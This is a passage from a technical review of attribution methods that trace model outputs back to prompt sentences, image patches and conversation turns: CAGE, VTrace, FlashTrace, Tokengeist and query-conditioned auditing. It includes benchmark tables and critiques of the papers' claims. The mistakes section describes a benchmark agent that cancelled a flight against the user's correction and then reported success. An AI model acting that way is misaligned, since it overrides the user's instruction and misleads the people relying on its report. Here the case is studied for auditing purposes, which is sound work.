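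Coverage is also a lenient measure. In the paper's worked Math example, relevant and irrelevant sentences alternate, so a method that scored every sentence equally would give each relevant one at least half of an equal share. That is enough for perfect coverage, even though the method would not distinguish relevant sentences from irrelevant ones. Some of CAGE's gain may therefore come from spreading credit more evenly.

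The deletion tests, which apply RISE and MAS to whole prompt sentences, are better evidence. CAGE scored better in all 120 comparisons, by an average of 16% on Math and 11% on the other two datasets. With sentence deletion on MorehopQA, for example, the RISE score of the larger Qwen model fell from 0.305 to 0.230, where lower is better. Other differences were tiny, such as 0.185 against 0.184 for context length probing on Facts. The consistency is convincing, but it is more realistic to expect an improvement of 11% to 16% than the 40% quoted in the abstract.

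To check whether CAGE needs its two constraints, Walker and Ewetz ran 100 MorehopQA examples with and without them on Qwen 3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. The table gives the RISE scores.

| Model and base method | Direct influence only | Full CAGE | Rows not normalised | Rows not normalised, negative scores kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, sentence deletion | 0.241 | 0.186 | 0.212 | 0.214 |
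| 8B, attention × Integrated Gradients | 0.364 | 0.351 | 0.346 | 0.354 |
| 14B, sentence deletion | 0.179 | 0.139 | 0.183 | 0.180 |

Normalising the rows helped a lot with sentence deletion. On the larger model, CAGE without normalisation was no better than direct influence alone. With the attention-based method, however, removing normalisation slightly improved the score, which contradicts the paper's claim that relaxing either constraint consistently makes results worse. Keeping negative scores made little difference once the rows were no longer normalised. No version kept negative scores and normalised the rows in some other way, so the experiment does not show that a good trace has to discard them.

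Two illustrated examples show how the method can fail. Without normalisation, the path sums grew so large that a sentence outside the selected output outweighed the two sentences being explained. Keeping the negative scores as well caused repeated sign changes, which removed the attribution to important prompt sentences.

### VTrace and the Katz series

VTrace, the method in *Tracing the Evidence* from September 2026, applies the same idea to models that reason in words about an image. Its graph has an edge from each token to every later token. For each edge, VTrace takes the vector that the source token sends to the receiving token through attention. If the source is part of the input, VTrace subtracts the average for tokens of the same kind, image or text. It then measures how well the result aligns with the receiver's total update, discards negative alignments, and averages over the layers.

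To combine the edges, VTrace uses a series based on Leo Katz's 1953 measure of status in social networks, which counts indirect connections as well as direct ones and weights them by length:

R = γŴ + γ²Ŵ² + γ³Ŵ³ + … = (I − γŴ)⁻¹ − I

Ŵ is the matrix of edge weights divided by its largest entry, and γ (gamma) controls how much weight longer paths get. This series also ends, because all edges run forward. With the same matrix and γ = 1, the series would give the same result as CAGE's formula.

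The matrices differ, however, because VTrace divides every weight by the same number instead of normalising each token's sources separately. In the refund graph, the largest weight is 0.6, so VTrace's scaling would raise B's edge to the note from 0.5 to 0.83, the note's edge to the decision from 0.6 to 1, and C's edge to the decision from 0.3 to 0.5. At γ = 1, A gets 1.00, B gets 0.83 and C gets 0.50. B and C tied under CAGE, but B now ranks well above C because the scaling enlarges two edges on B's path and only one on C's. So γ = 1 does not treat paths of different lengths neutrally. In this graph, γ = 0.6 would undo the scaling and restore CAGE's scores.

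VTrace then gives each token r a single score:

uᵣ = (1 + incomingᵣ) · outgoingᵣ

The incoming part is the total path weight that reaches r from earlier tokens, and the outgoing part is the total from r to the text under explanation. Their product covers paths that pass through r, and the added 1 covers paths that begin there. In the refund graph, nothing comes before A, B and C, so their scores are the same as above. The note has an incoming total of 1.67 and an outgoing total of 1, so its score is 2.67. The score therefore measures how much influence passes through a token. If visual information reaches the answer through a word in the question, that word and the image patch can both get credit for the same path. CAGE instead counts each path once, at the original input where it starts.

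The last stage puts image and text scores on a common scale. VTrace masks the image, the text and then both, and records the fall in the response's log-probability each time. The Shapley value for the image is

φ(image) = ½ · [D(image) + D(both) − D(text)]

where D is the fall. If masking the image costs 2, masking the text costs 5 and masking both costs 9, the image's value is 3 and the text's is 6. VTrace then multiplies all image scores by one factor so that they make up a third of the total. This changes how patches rank against words, but leaves the order within each group alone.

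### Results on images and text

*Tracing the Evidence* compares VTrace with seven other methods on six visual reasoning benchmarks, mainly using an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model. When image patches and words were ranked together, VTrace improved the average RISE insertion score by 7.1% and the deletion score by 18.0% over the best of the other methods on each benchmark. When only image patches were ranked, the improvements were 6.8% and 9.3%.

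Summing influence over paths contributed most of the improvement in the paper's ablation, which removed one component at a time and averaged the RISE scores across benchmarks. Higher scores are better for insertion, and lower scores are better for deletion.

| Version | Insertion, image and text | Deletion, image and text | Insertion, image only | Deletion, image only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full VTrace | 0.610 | 0.187 | 0.631 | 0.327 |
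| Without subtracting averages | 0.599 | 0.200 | 0.625 | 0.340 |
| Without indirect paths | 0.470 | 0.273 | 0.578 | 0.362 |
| Without image-text scaling | 0.602 | 0.200 | 0.631 | 0.327 |

In another experiment, summing over all paths shifted credit away from nearby text. With direct edges only, 22% of a generated token's credit went to the token immediately before it and 58% to the previous 20. With all paths, the token immediately before it received 5%, and 75% went to tokens more than 20 positions back. The image's share of the answer's credit grew from 0.7% with direct edges to 1.6% with paths of up to two edges, 6.2% with up to eight and 8.5% with all paths. Much of the visual evidence evidently reaches the answer through long paths, which a method limited to a few edges would miss.

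These tests, like the deletion tests of Pan and colleagues, score the whole original response, so they do not show whether the final answer would have changed. CAGE's deletion tests also keep the original output and have the same limitation.

The best value of γ depended on the base scores. It was 1 for VTrace but around 0.5 when the same series was applied to IFR, so an analyst who uses a different base method would have to tune γ again. CAGE has no equivalent setting because normalising each row fixes the balance between short and long paths. CAGE was not among the seven rivals, so it is unclear which way of summing paths works better.

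VTrace took a median of 0.26 seconds to explain all the generated tokens, compared with 0.24 seconds for a single span, because it builds the matrix only once. At about 3,000 tokens, it used 31 GB of memory, compared with 87 GB for AttnLRP. It needs access to the model's internal states.

The advantage also held on other models, with a few exceptions. On the 8-billion-parameter InternVL3.5, attention rollout scored higher than VTrace at image-only insertion on a set of visual puzzles, 0.622 to 0.617. In one illustrated example, a question about balls on a snooker table, VTrace assigned credit to the player and the table edge as well as the balls, and captured less of the measured evidence than AttnLRP. The researchers suggest that VTrace can miss important parts of an image when the written reasoning does not clearly reflect them.

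## Tracing back in hops over weighted spans of reasoning

Summing over every path requires scoring each generated token against every token before it. If the model wrote M tokens and the whole context has N, that means on the order of M × N scores, and a method such as IFR has to process a vector of several thousand numbers for each. Pan and colleagues report that IFR took more than 38 minutes to explain a 5,000-token response to a 100-token prompt, while their own method, FlashTrace, took less than 20 seconds.

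FlashTrace, which Pan and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, saves this time with two approximations. It explains a span of generated text as if it were a single token, and it traces credit back through the reasoning for only a fixed number of hops.

### Scoring a whole span in one pass

FlashTrace uses the same score as IFR, called proximity(z, y), which measures how much smaller an internal vector y would be without a contribution z. If y is (3, 1) and z is (2, 0), removing z reduces the sum of y's absolute values from 4 to 2, so the score is 2.

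When generated token i attends to source token j, the source contributes αᵢⱼ · vⱼ through each attention head. The attention weight αᵢⱼ is a single number that depends on both tokens, but the vector vⱼ depends only on the source. To explain a span S, FlashTrace adds up the vectors of all the tokens in the span, and then adds up everything that source j contributed to them:

Y = Σ yᵢ, for i in S

Zⱼ = Σ αᵢⱼ · vⱼ = vⱼ · Σ αᵢⱼ, for i in S

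The source's score is proximity(Zⱼ, Y). FlashTrace computes vⱼ only once per source, however long the span is, because vⱼ factors out of the sum. It repeats this in every layer, normalises the scores and adds them up.

With vectors of length D, scoring token by token takes about M · N · D operations per layer, while FlashTrace takes about N · (M + D). For 5,000 generated tokens and a typical D of 4,096, FlashTrace needs about 2,250 times fewer operations, although its measured speedup over IFR was only about 130 times. The conference abstract describes the computation as linear in the length of the text. This slightly understates the growth, because FlashTrace still has to add up M · N attention weights. Pan and colleagues call this part negligible because it consists of simple additions. But at 5,000 generated tokens it already makes up more than half of the operations, so the computation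 will eventually grow faster than linearly if the response grows with the context.

Adding the vectors before scoring them can also change the result. Suppose a span has two tokens with the vectors (3, 0) and (−3, 1), and a source contributes (2, 0) to each. Scored separately, the source gets 2 for the first token and 0 for the second. When the vectors are added first, the target is (0, 1), the contribution is (4, 0), and the source scores 0. Its effect on the first token is lost because the first coordinates of the two targets cancel. Pan and colleagues mention this possibility and say they did not see it harm their results.

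FlashTrace also simplifies how it assigns credit within the network. In every layer, it gives the token at a position credit for everything that position contributed. In the higher layers, however, the position may already hold information from many other tokens, which is the problem attention rollout is meant to solve. A full stop that has gathered information from its whole sentence, for example, gets the credit for that information. This may partly explain a failure that Pan and colleagues describe, in which formatting and connecting words receive more credit than their meaning warrants.

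### Using one hop's scores to weight the next

A single pass over the answer still leaves most of the credit on the reasoning. FlashTrace passes it back as follows:

1. Explain the answer. Every token in the context gets a share of the credit, and the shares sum to one.
2. Make the reasoning the new target, with each token weighted by the share it just received. The target vector is Σ wⱼ · yⱼ over the reasoning tokens, where wⱼ is token j's share.
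3. Explain this weighted target, which gives a new set of shares.
4. Scale the new shares of the original inputs by the fraction of credit that was still on the reasoning, and add them to the inputs' earlier scores.

The weights are single numbers, so the saving from the previous section carries over and each hop costs about the same as the first pass. If sₖ stands for the original inputs' shares after hop k, and ρₖ for the reasoning's total share, the final scores are

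s₀ + ρ₀ · s₁ + ρ₀ · ρ₁ · s₂ + …

Credit can fall on earlier words of the answer itself. The algorithm neither counts this credit as input nor passes it back, so the final scores can add up to less than one even after many hops.

In the longer refund example, the agent writes a note and then a summary before deciding. The decision's attribution weights are 0.5 on the summary, 0.3 on the note and 0.2 on the receipt (C). The summary's weights are 0.8 on the note and 0.2 on C, and the note's are split equally between the purchase date (A) and the unopened item (B). The table is calculated as if explaining the note and summary together gave the weighted average of explaining each alone. This is only roughly true because of the cancellation problem.

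| Passes | A | B | C | Still on generated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pass only | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| One extra hop | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Two extra hops | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0 |

Two extra hops recover the full path sum that CAGE computes with its matrix formula. Stopping after one leaves 40% of the credit unassigned and gives C twice the score of A or B, although the complete trace ranks C last. A and B score too low because part of their influence passes through both the note and the summary.

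### What stopping early costs

The reasoning's share fell from 80% to 50% between the first and second passes in this example, because the generated text was so short. In a long response it may fall more slowly. If every pass leaves 80% of its credit on reasoning, the first assigns 20% of the total to the inputs, and one extra hop brings this to

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36

After k extra hops, the inputs have received 1 − ρᵏ⁺¹ of the total. When ρ is 0.8, they have received 59% after three extra hops, and it takes ten to pass 90%.

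The missing credit doesn't affect the ranking of the inputs if it would have been divided among them in the same proportions as the credit already assigned. This is more likely when each reasoning sentence takes its facts directly from the prompt and the answer draws on all of those sentences. One extra hop covers every reasoning token at once, so it can reach all of these facts. It will miss facts that affected the answer only through a chain of several reasoning sentences, such as a number used early in a long calculation.

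Pan and colleagues use one extra hop in all their main experiments because they found that this usually resolves the dependencies in the reasoning. They tested this choice on MorehopQA, the dataset of questions that need several pieces of information. Lower scores are better on both measures.

| Extra hops | RISE | MAS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.127 | 0.209 |
| 1 | 0.128 | 0.205 |
| 2 | 0.130 | 0.206 |
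| 3 | 0.133 | 0.209 |

On this dataset, one extra hop made RISE very slightly worse and improved MAS by 2%, and the MAS improvement had gone by the third hop. These numbers do not support their claim that the first pass alone performs poorly and that one extra hop significantly improves faithfulness. The first pass alone was enough here. This is surprising because the deletion test measures the probability of the reasoning as well as the answer, which should favour a method that traces what shaped the reasoning.

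As intended, the hops moved credit from the reasoning to the inputs between the first pass and the next, averaged over 100 MorehopQA examples. The credit that stayed on the reasoning also shifted towards its earlier parts. However, the hops did not improve the order in which the inputs were ranked.

FlashTrace's advantage over IFR on this dataset must therefore come mostly from something other than the extra hops. IFR scored 0.146 on RISE and 0.228 on MAS, and FlashTrace beat both scores without any extra hops. In these comparisons, IFR computes attributions for each answer token separately and averages the scores, while FlashTrace sums the vectors first. Pan and colleagues introduced the summed target mainly to save time, but it also seems to have improved the scores.

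### The exact calculation as a comparison

To find out how much the approximations lose, Pan and colleagues built a slower method called exhaustive token-level rollout, which applies IFR to each reasoning token at every hop without merging tokens into spans. They compared it with the faster method on the same MorehopQA examples.

| Method | Time | RISE | MAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFR, answer tokens only | Not given | 0.146 | 0.228 |
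| FlashTrace, one extra hop | 0.72 s | 0.128 | 0.205 |
| Exhaustive rollout | 11.2 s | 0.116 | 0.193 |

Pan and colleagues say that FlashTrace matches the exhaustive method, but its scores are about 10% worse on RISE and 6% worse on MAS. The scores are close, but the gaps equal two thirds of FlashTrace's lead over IFR on RISE and about half of its lead on MAS.

Tracing through the reasoning appears to help on MorehopQA when the tokens stay separate, although it looks pointless from the hop test alone. The exhaustive method starts from the same IFR scores as the baseline and improves RISE from 0.146 to 0.116 by tracing them back. The hop test probably shows no benefit because merging the whole reasoning into one vector blurs the information that later hops need. Pan and colleagues similarly suggest that noise builds up in the signal over repeated hops.

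*Tracing the Evidence* supports the same conclusion. VTrace keeps a separate score for every pair of tokens, and adding longer paths improved its rankings of both image patches and question words, whether the test removed or restored them. Including every path gave the best results. These were visual tasks with a different base attribution, so the results don't show how many hops a text pipeline needs, but they are evidence against treating one extra hop as a general rule.

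The caption to the comparison with exhaustive rollout describes a reduction from hours to seconds, but the exhaustive method took 11 seconds when measured. An analyst tracing a response of a few hundred tokens can usually wait that long. Pan and colleagues themselves recommend the exhaustive method when the evidence is spread thinly over many tokens, because FlashTrace then gives only a rough location.

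### Where FlashTrace gained most

The main tests used Qwen-3 8B on examples it had answered correctly, with 100 for most datasets and 66 for HotpotQA. All RULER tasks had contexts of 1,024 tokens. The table compares FlashTrace with IFR, the strongest baseline overall. Each cell gives the FlashTrace result first, and a higher recovery rate is better.

| Task | Recovery rate | RISE | MAS |
|---|---|---|---|
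| Variable tracking, three chains of 2 links | 0.698 / 0.136 | 0.132 / 0.161 | 0.187 / 0.231 |
| Variable tracking, one chain of 4 links | 0.755 / 0.253 | 0.110 / 0.102 | 0.166 / 0.148 |
| Variable tracking, one chain of 10 links | 0.514 / 0.155 | 0.143 / 0.153 | 0.198 / 0.201 |
| Needle retrieval, 2 keys | 0.483 / 0.471 | 0.068 / 0.075 | 0.163 / 0.140 |
| Needle retrieval, 8 keys | 0.075 / 0.012 | 0.352 / 0.371 | 0.427 / 0.460 |
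| HotpotQA | 0.384 / 0.268 | 0.033 / 0.074 | 0.128 / 0.166 |
| MATH | – | 0.348 / 0.354 | 0.446 / 0.490 |
| MorehopQA | – | 0.128 / 0.146 | 0.205 / 0.228 |

FlashTrace's gains are by far the largest on variable tracking, in which the model follows a chain of assignments scattered among filler. With three chains of two links, FlashTrace found 70% of the key tokens, IFR found 14%, and AttnLRP, the best of the other methods, found 21%. But the deletion scores for the same task barely differ, and on the four-link chain FlashTrace did worse than IFR on both deletion scores.

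A possible explanation is that the recovery rate counts only the top 10% of the ranking. If IFR placed the key tokens just below that cut-off, behind question and formatting tokens, its recovery rate would be very low, but a deletion test would soon reach them. This fits with *DeltaTrace*, which reported much higher recovery for AttnLRP when measuring only within the passage body. FlashTrace may therefore be much better at putting the right tokens at the top, but only slightly better at ordering the whole input.

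It is also unclear how much of this gain comes from the extra hop. Pan and colleagues ran their hop test only on MorehopQA. Tracing back should matter more in variable tracking, where the answer depends on each link of the chain, so a hop test on that task would be the most direct check of FlashTrace's central claim.

In needle retrieval, the model has to find planted facts in a long text, which requires little reasoning. Three tests had the model look up two, four or eight keys, and three had it report two, four or eight values for a single key. FlashTrace's RISE scores were equal to or slightly better than IFR's in all six, but its MAS scores were worse in four, including the two easiest. With eight keys, FlashTrace's recovery rate was 7.5%, below the 10% expected from a random ordering. With two values for one key, its recovery rate was 55.6%, compared with 57.5% for IFR.

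On the deletion tests, FlashTrace's clearest improvement was on HotpotQA, where the model combines facts from two supporting paragraphs. Its RISE score there was less than half of IFR's. Its recovery rate was 0.384, compared with 0.335 for context length probing, the best baseline on that measure. That rate may be better than it looks, because whole paragraphs count as key text. If they make up a fifth of the input, even a perfect ranking can fit only half of them into the top 10%.

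Pan and colleagues then repeated the HotpotQA test at 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, including questions that the model had answered wrongly. FlashTrace's RISE score improved from 0.036 to 0.025 with the longer context, which they take as evidence that the method is reliable on long texts. But IFR improved by almost the same proportion, from 0.059 to 0.040, so the test probably just became easier with more filler. FlashTrace kept its lead at both lengths.

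On MATH, a set of competition problems, FlashTrace was 2% better than IFR on RISE and 9% better on MAS. The RISE gap was wider with Llama 3.1 8B, where FlashTrace scored 0.391 and IFR scored 0.435.

The result for code is harder to interpret. Pan and colleagues had Qwen-3 8B solve 133 Python exercises from the Aider benchmark, and traced the generated code back to the instructions and the unfinished code file. FlashTrace scored 0.013 on RISE. IFR scored 0.710 when it explained only the last line of code, and 0.707 when it averaged scores over individual tokens. The gap between FlashTrace and the last-line version is not surprising, because one line represents a whole program poorly. But summing instead of averaging made a difference of only 0.006 on MATH, so it seems unlikely to explain a gap of 0.69 here. Something else about the targets or the inputs probably differed, and the result is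 weak evidence about tracing.

Attribution results also depend on which part of the response is explained. When Pan and colleagues explained only the final token of the response on HotpotQA, RISE rose from 0.033 to 0.214 and the share of key tokens recovered fell from 38% to 16%. An analyst who explains only one convenient token may therefore miss most of the sources, even with the same attribution method.

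*Tracing the Evidence* independently compares FlashTrace with IFR on six visual reasoning benchmarks. When image patches and words were ranked together, FlashTrace beat IFR on every benchmark, with an average insertion score of 0.573 against 0.536 and an average deletion score of 0.224 against 0.249. When only image patches were ranked, the average insertion score was 0.585 for FlashTrace and 0.577 for IFR.

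### When the speed matters

The 130-fold speedup applies to a long response and a very short prompt. Pan and colleagues measured it on five GPUs with 400 GB of memory in total, holding the prompt at 100 tokens while the response grew to 5,000. FlashTrace saves time by merging generated tokens, so it saves less when the response is short.

On HotpotQA with 4,096 tokens of context, FlashTrace took 9.1 seconds, IFR 12.7 and AttnLRP 2.6. FlashTrace was only 1.4 times as fast as IFR and took more than three times as long as AttnLRP, though its deletion scores were far better than AttnLRP's. An agent that reads long documents and writes short notes is closer to this case than to the 5,000-token response.

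The attention weights also take up a lot of memory, because FlashTrace needs them for every layer and their number grows with the square of the context length. Pan and colleagues offer a version that recomputes each layer's weights as needed and then discards them. On a 4-billion-parameter model with 2,048 tokens, this cut peak memory from 35.4 to 13.4 GiB and raised the time from 2.0 to 2.8 seconds.

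Part of the slowness comes from the proximity score, whose absolute values prevent a GPU from scoring all pairs of tokens with a single matrix multiplication. VTrace instead measures alignment with an inner product, which reduces to matrix multiplication. This probably helps explain how it can score every pair in a fraction of a second. For responses of a few thousand tokens, changing the base attribution may therefore be a better way to save time than merging the reasoning and stopping after one hop.

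## Tracing across conversation turns and tool calls

CAGE and FlashTrace trace text that a model wrote in one go. But in a conversation with an agent, the user adds facts halfway through, the agent replies several times, and tools return text that no language model wrote. Tang and colleagues built Tokengeist for this setting. It explains one turn at a time, where a turn is the system prompt or a single message from the user, the assistant or a tool.

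One example comes from TauBench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers. In turn 28, the agent tells a customer that "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". This claim rests on turn 24, where the agent decided the customer was eligible. The agent based that decision on the customer's health reason for cancelling (turn 23) and the insurance field in a booking record (turn 9). It had found the record through a chain of lookups that started from the user ID in turn 3.

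A single attribution pass over the whole conversation scores turn 27 highest, a tool result that confirms the cancellation but contains nothing about insurance eligibility. The pass misses turns 3 and 23. Tang and colleagues call this provenance collapse. It is absorption across conversation turns instead of within one generated text.

### Following the refund back

Tokengeist starts from the span of text that the analyst wants explained and works backward:

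1. Split all earlier turns into sentences and score each sentence with a base attribution method.
2. Give each turn the score of its highest-scoring sentence.
3. Select the three highest-scoring turns.
4. Stop at any selected turn that came from the user or the system prompt. If the assistant wrote the turn, return to step 1 and explain its full text. If the turn is a tool result, go to the assistant turn that made the call and continue from there.

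Scoring whole sentences evens out attention spikes on punctuation and common words. Taking the maximum in step 2 prevents a long turn from ranking highest just because it contains many mildly relevant sentences.

The link from a tool result to its call has a fixed score of 1. Tokengeist needs this link because no model generated the tool result, so there is no attention or probability to explain. In the airline example, the link leads from the booking record in turn 9 to the lookup that fetched it, and the trace then continues towards the user ID in turn 3.

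The source Tokengeist reports may not be the turn where a fact entered the conversation. Turn 3 determined which record the agent fetched, but the fact that the customer had insurance came from turn 9, which Tokengeist treats as intermediate because it is a tool result. An engineer who suspects a database error should therefore check the tool results along the path as well as its endpoints. Because tracing stops at user turns, a branch also ends at a reply like "yes, go ahead", even though the customer was agreeing to something the agent had proposed.

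Tokengeist produces a graph of the turns behind an answer, without a total score for each original input. Unlike CAGE, it does not multiply scores along paths or divide up credit.

### Pruning, merging and cost

Selecting three turns at every step brings in weak links. Once the graph is complete, Tokengeist prunes it by comparing each link with the strongest one from the same turn:

keep the link if its score ≥ 0.85 × the highest score from that turn

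If the three scores are 0.40, 0.36 and 0.20, the cut-off is 0.34, which removes the third link. The cut-off is relative because scores from different steps do not share a common scale. It can remove a necessary source when another source scores much higher. For instance, the final trace would leave out the health reason in turn 23 if it scored less than 85% as high as the booking record.

Tang and colleagues tested pruning on 30 held-out conversations from ConFETTI, a collection of dialogues in which an assistant calls functions for a user. With average attention as the base method, following only the best link gave an edge F1 of 0.729. Keeping all three links without pruning lowered it to 0.490, and pruning them raised it to 0.736. So a branching trace needs pruning, but branching added less than 0.01 on these conversations. Branching may help more on TauBench, where answers more often combine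 several sources.

When a second path reaches a turn that is already in the graph, Tokengeist adds the new link without explaining the turn again. This merging reduces computation. Tang and colleagues give a worst case on the order of 3⁸, or 6,561, attribution calls for three branches and the default depth of eight links. But if each turn needs explaining only once, a conversation of 27 turns needs at most 27 calls. With average attention, a trace took about 0.6 seconds on ConFETTI, compared with 0.2 seconds for a single pass, and about 1.2 seconds on TauBench.

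The depth limit counts every link, including the fixed ones. Each lookup uses two links, one from the result to the call and one from the call to whatever supplied its arguments, so eight links cover about four lookups in a row. Tang and colleagues say this limit cuts off no annotated path, but their longest has 17 links, so the limit could remove the oldest turns in the deepest traces unless a shorter route also reaches them. The average loss is probably small, because edge F1 levelled off at a depth of about four on ConFETTI and eight on TauBench.

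### A benchmark of annotated conversations

To test Tokengeist, Tang and colleagues created MTCABench, which has 3,970 target spans from 685 conversations, 109 from ConFETTI and 576 from TauBench. The targets are specific details in assistant turns, such as an ID, a date or an amount, and each has a reference graph of the turns it depends on. About 85% of the ConFETTI targets and 92% of the TauBench targets depend on a chain of at least two links.

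Language models did most of the annotation. GPT-5.4 chose the targets, and four OpenAI models each drew a graph for every target. The instructions allowed a link only if the later turn would be wrong, incomplete or impossible without the earlier one, and the models had to support each link with an exact quotation. Tang and colleagues preferred graphs that contained exactly the same turns as another model's graph, and rejected any that failed automatic checks for errors such as links to later turns. One author settled 52 disputed or borderline cases without knowing which model had drawn each graph.

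Three authors also reviewed 100 of GPT-5.4's original graphs. They accepted 95% as correct or having only minor issues, although their ratings matched exactly on only 64 before discussion. Of the original graphs, 19% failed the automatic checks. The final graphs are probably better, but the review did not measure their accuracy. The graphs record where the information in a conversation came from, which does not necessarily show causation.

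### How much recursion improves the trace

Tang and colleagues ran Tokengeist with four open models of up to 8 billion parameters, on the 3,592 targets not set aside for tuning. With average attention as the base method, a single pass reached 11% to 38% of the original sources, depending on the model and dataset. Tokengeist reached 82% to 94%.

The table shows edge F1 as a percentage, averaged over the four models. "Tool link" means a single pass plus the fixed link from tool results to calls. AttnTrace averages attention over 30 random samples of the context. ContextCite fits a linear model to the effects of random deletions. Semantic retrieval measures how similar each sentence is to the target, without using the model's internals.

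| Base method | Single pass, ConFETTI | Single pass, TauBench | Tool link, ConFETTI | Tool link, TauBench | Tokengeist, ConFETTI | Tokengeist, TauBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 38.4 | 18.8 | 56.7 | 30.4 | 70.3 | 52.5 |
| AT2 | 40.2 | 18.1 | 58.5 | 28.7 | 72.4 | 54.5 |
| AttnTrace | 24.5 | 11.8 | 34.2 | 14.6 | 42.5 | 20.8 |
| ContextCite | 38.1 | 17.1 | – | – | 65.8 | 48.6 |
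| Semantic retrieval | 26.7 | 10.3 | – | – | 37.4 | 14.7 |

With average attention, the tool link accounts for over half of the gain on ConFETTI and about a third on TauBench. The annotation instructions required this same link, so once a trace reaches a tool result, its next link is correct by definition. The remaining gain comes from recursion through assistant turns and is larger on TauBench, where the chains are longer.

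Source recall shows the separate effects of the tool link and recursion more clearly. On TauBench, the tool link raised recall only from 15% to 16% with average attention, and adding recursion raised it to 87%. On ConFETTI, the link raised recall from 34% to 52%, and adding recursion raised it to 92%.

These recall figures overstate the quality of the traces. Tokengeist's graphs averaged about 18 turns on TauBench, where a whole conversation averages about 27, and a method that visits most of a conversation will find most of its sources. Under Tokengeist, semantic retrieval reached 83% of the TauBench sources, almost as many as average attention, but its edge F1 was only 15%. Edge F1 is therefore a better measure of whether a trace followed the right route, and even the best base method averaged only 54.5% on TauBench.

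Recursion also depends on the quality of the base method. With the small Phi-4-mini model on TauBench, AttnTrace scored 8.7% in a single pass and 9.2% under Tokengeist. AT2, the trained method, beat average attention on TauBench with three of the four models, including Qwen 2.5, where it scored 63% against 55%. With Llama 3.1, however, it scored 40% against 53%, so an analyst can't assume that AT2 is the safer choice.

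ContextCite is a useful check because it relies on deletions instead of attention. Its gains from recursion were nearly as large as attention's, and it beat average attention on TauBench edge F1 with two of the four models. This is good evidence that the gains from recursion don't depend on a quirk of attention. But a typical ConFETTI conversation has 77 sentences and each ContextCite call used only 64 random deletions, so the individual scores are poorly determined. A recursive ContextCite trace also took 70 seconds on average on TauBench.

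Single-pass attention did well when the target came directly from one source, but its edge F1 fell below 35% on chains, where Tokengeist reached 70%. Targets with several independent sources were hardest: single-pass attention averaged 23% and Tokengeist reached 52%.

Deeper sources also tend to be more turns back, so distance alone could explain some of the collapse. Tang and colleagues therefore grouped the TauBench sources by both depth and distance. Among sources within four turns of the target, single-pass attention found 59% of those one link away and 21% of those two or three links away. Among sources one link away, it found only 19% of those ten or more turns back. Depth therefore lowers recovery even when distance is short, but distance seems to matter about as much. Tokengeist found at least 91% of the sources ten or more turns back at every depth.

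Finding the right words within a turn is harder than finding the right turn. Span F1 measures the overlap between the words a trace highlights and the annotated quotation. With average attention, Tokengeist raised it from 12% to 47% on ConFETTI and from 5% to 36% on TauBench. The trace often identifies the right turn, but the reader still has to find the relevant passage. Using whole turns as nodes also causes other errors, which a later section covers.

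### Reading a transcript that another model wrote

GPT-4.1 generated the agent's side of the TauBench conversations, so Tokengeist has to use an open model as a surrogate, attributing each span as if the open model had generated it.

A surrogate reader can find where the information in a claim appears, but it can't show which copy the original model used. If a reservation number appears in the customer's message and in two tool results, the surrogate may pick one copy even though GPT-4.1 relied on another. It also can't show that GPT-4.1 would have replied differently without the turn the surrogate picked.

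Two models' scores probably agree more closely when the models are more similar. *AttriBoT* (2024) proposes using a small model to score the text of a larger one from the same family, and reports that the two models' leave-one-out scores are highly correlated. *Surrogate Fidelity* found much weaker agreement when an open model stood in for a closed one.

Tang and colleagues tested whether the mismatch distorts their results by having Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 regenerate the assistant turns, while keeping the recorded user turns and tool results. Because a recorded tool result makes sense only after the call that produced it, they generated up to eight versions of each call and kept the first that matched the original. The models reproduced between 44% and 51% of the calls. When no version matched, Tang and colleagues kept the recorded call. They scored only targets whose whole annotated path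 consisted of regenerated text.

Tokengeist still beat a single pass with every base method. With Llama and average attention, edge F1 rose from 52.5% to 83.0% on ConFETTI and from 32.1% to 58.7% on the airline conversations from TauBench. Scores were usually higher than on the original transcripts of the same conversations, but the remaining targets also had shorter chains. For example, a single pass already reached 70% of the sources on Llama's ConFETTI transcripts. Recursion therefore helped in both settings, but because the chain lengths differed, the test cannot measure how much accuracy a surrogate loses.

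In the same experiment, on 36 turns that Llama had written, attention values from reading the finished text were almost identical to those recorded during generation. But when Tang and colleagues removed the system prompt that Llama had used, the three highest-ranked turns stayed the same in at most 8% of cases. This is a problem for audits of closed agents, because the auditor often lacks the full system prompt. The recorded TauBench conversations also leave out the agent's policy, so a trace can evidently match the annotated graph well without reproducing the attention that produced the text.

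### Mistakes and the instructions an agent ignored

Tracing can also help find where an error entered. In one ConFETTI conversation, the user asks to cancel a flight and a hotel, then says to cancel only the hotel. The agent cancels the flight anyway and reports success. The annotated graph traces this report to the first request, because the agent acted on it and ignored the correction.

On mistakes like this one, Tokengeist with average attention raised the F1 for finding the source of the error from 0.16 to 0.66, but the F1 for finding the evidence that should have prevented the error stayed at about 0.3. The benchmark has only 108 such evidence targets, but the pattern makes sense because a trace of the agent's actions need not include an instruction the agent ignored.

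### Different questions about one action

*Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) makes the auditor's question part of the input to attribution. If an agent cancels a reservation, an auditor who asks which policy allowed the cancellation needs the relevant policy clause, while one who asks where the reservation number came from needs the customer's request. A single ranking of what influenced the action would mix the two.

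Earlier work on agents did not make this distinction. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended attribution from locating errors to explaining why an agent acted as it did. In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) annotated more than 1,300 agent histories with exactly one primary cause for each action, and added an ordered chain for some unsafe actions. They argue that an unordered list of causes would be more ambiguous and harder to annotate consistently. They also treat a tool call and its result as one unit. This avoids the need for a fixed link, but it cannot separate a bad request from bad data.

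For a given question, Liu and colleagues label each part of the history as a source, an intermediate or neither. A source is where the relevant basis for the action first takes effect. An intermediate is a later part that carries, changes or applies that basis. Their benchmark, A³Bench, has 1,396 questions of four kinds, and the table gives an example of each.

| Question about | Action | Source | Intermediates |
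|---|---|---|---|
| Policy basis | Cancelling a booking | Policy clause requiring the customer's explicit confirmation | The agent's request for confirmation and the customer's "yes" |
| Origin of a value | Changing an address to one with ZIP code 77242 | Tool result that first showed the ZIP code | An earlier address change that reused it |
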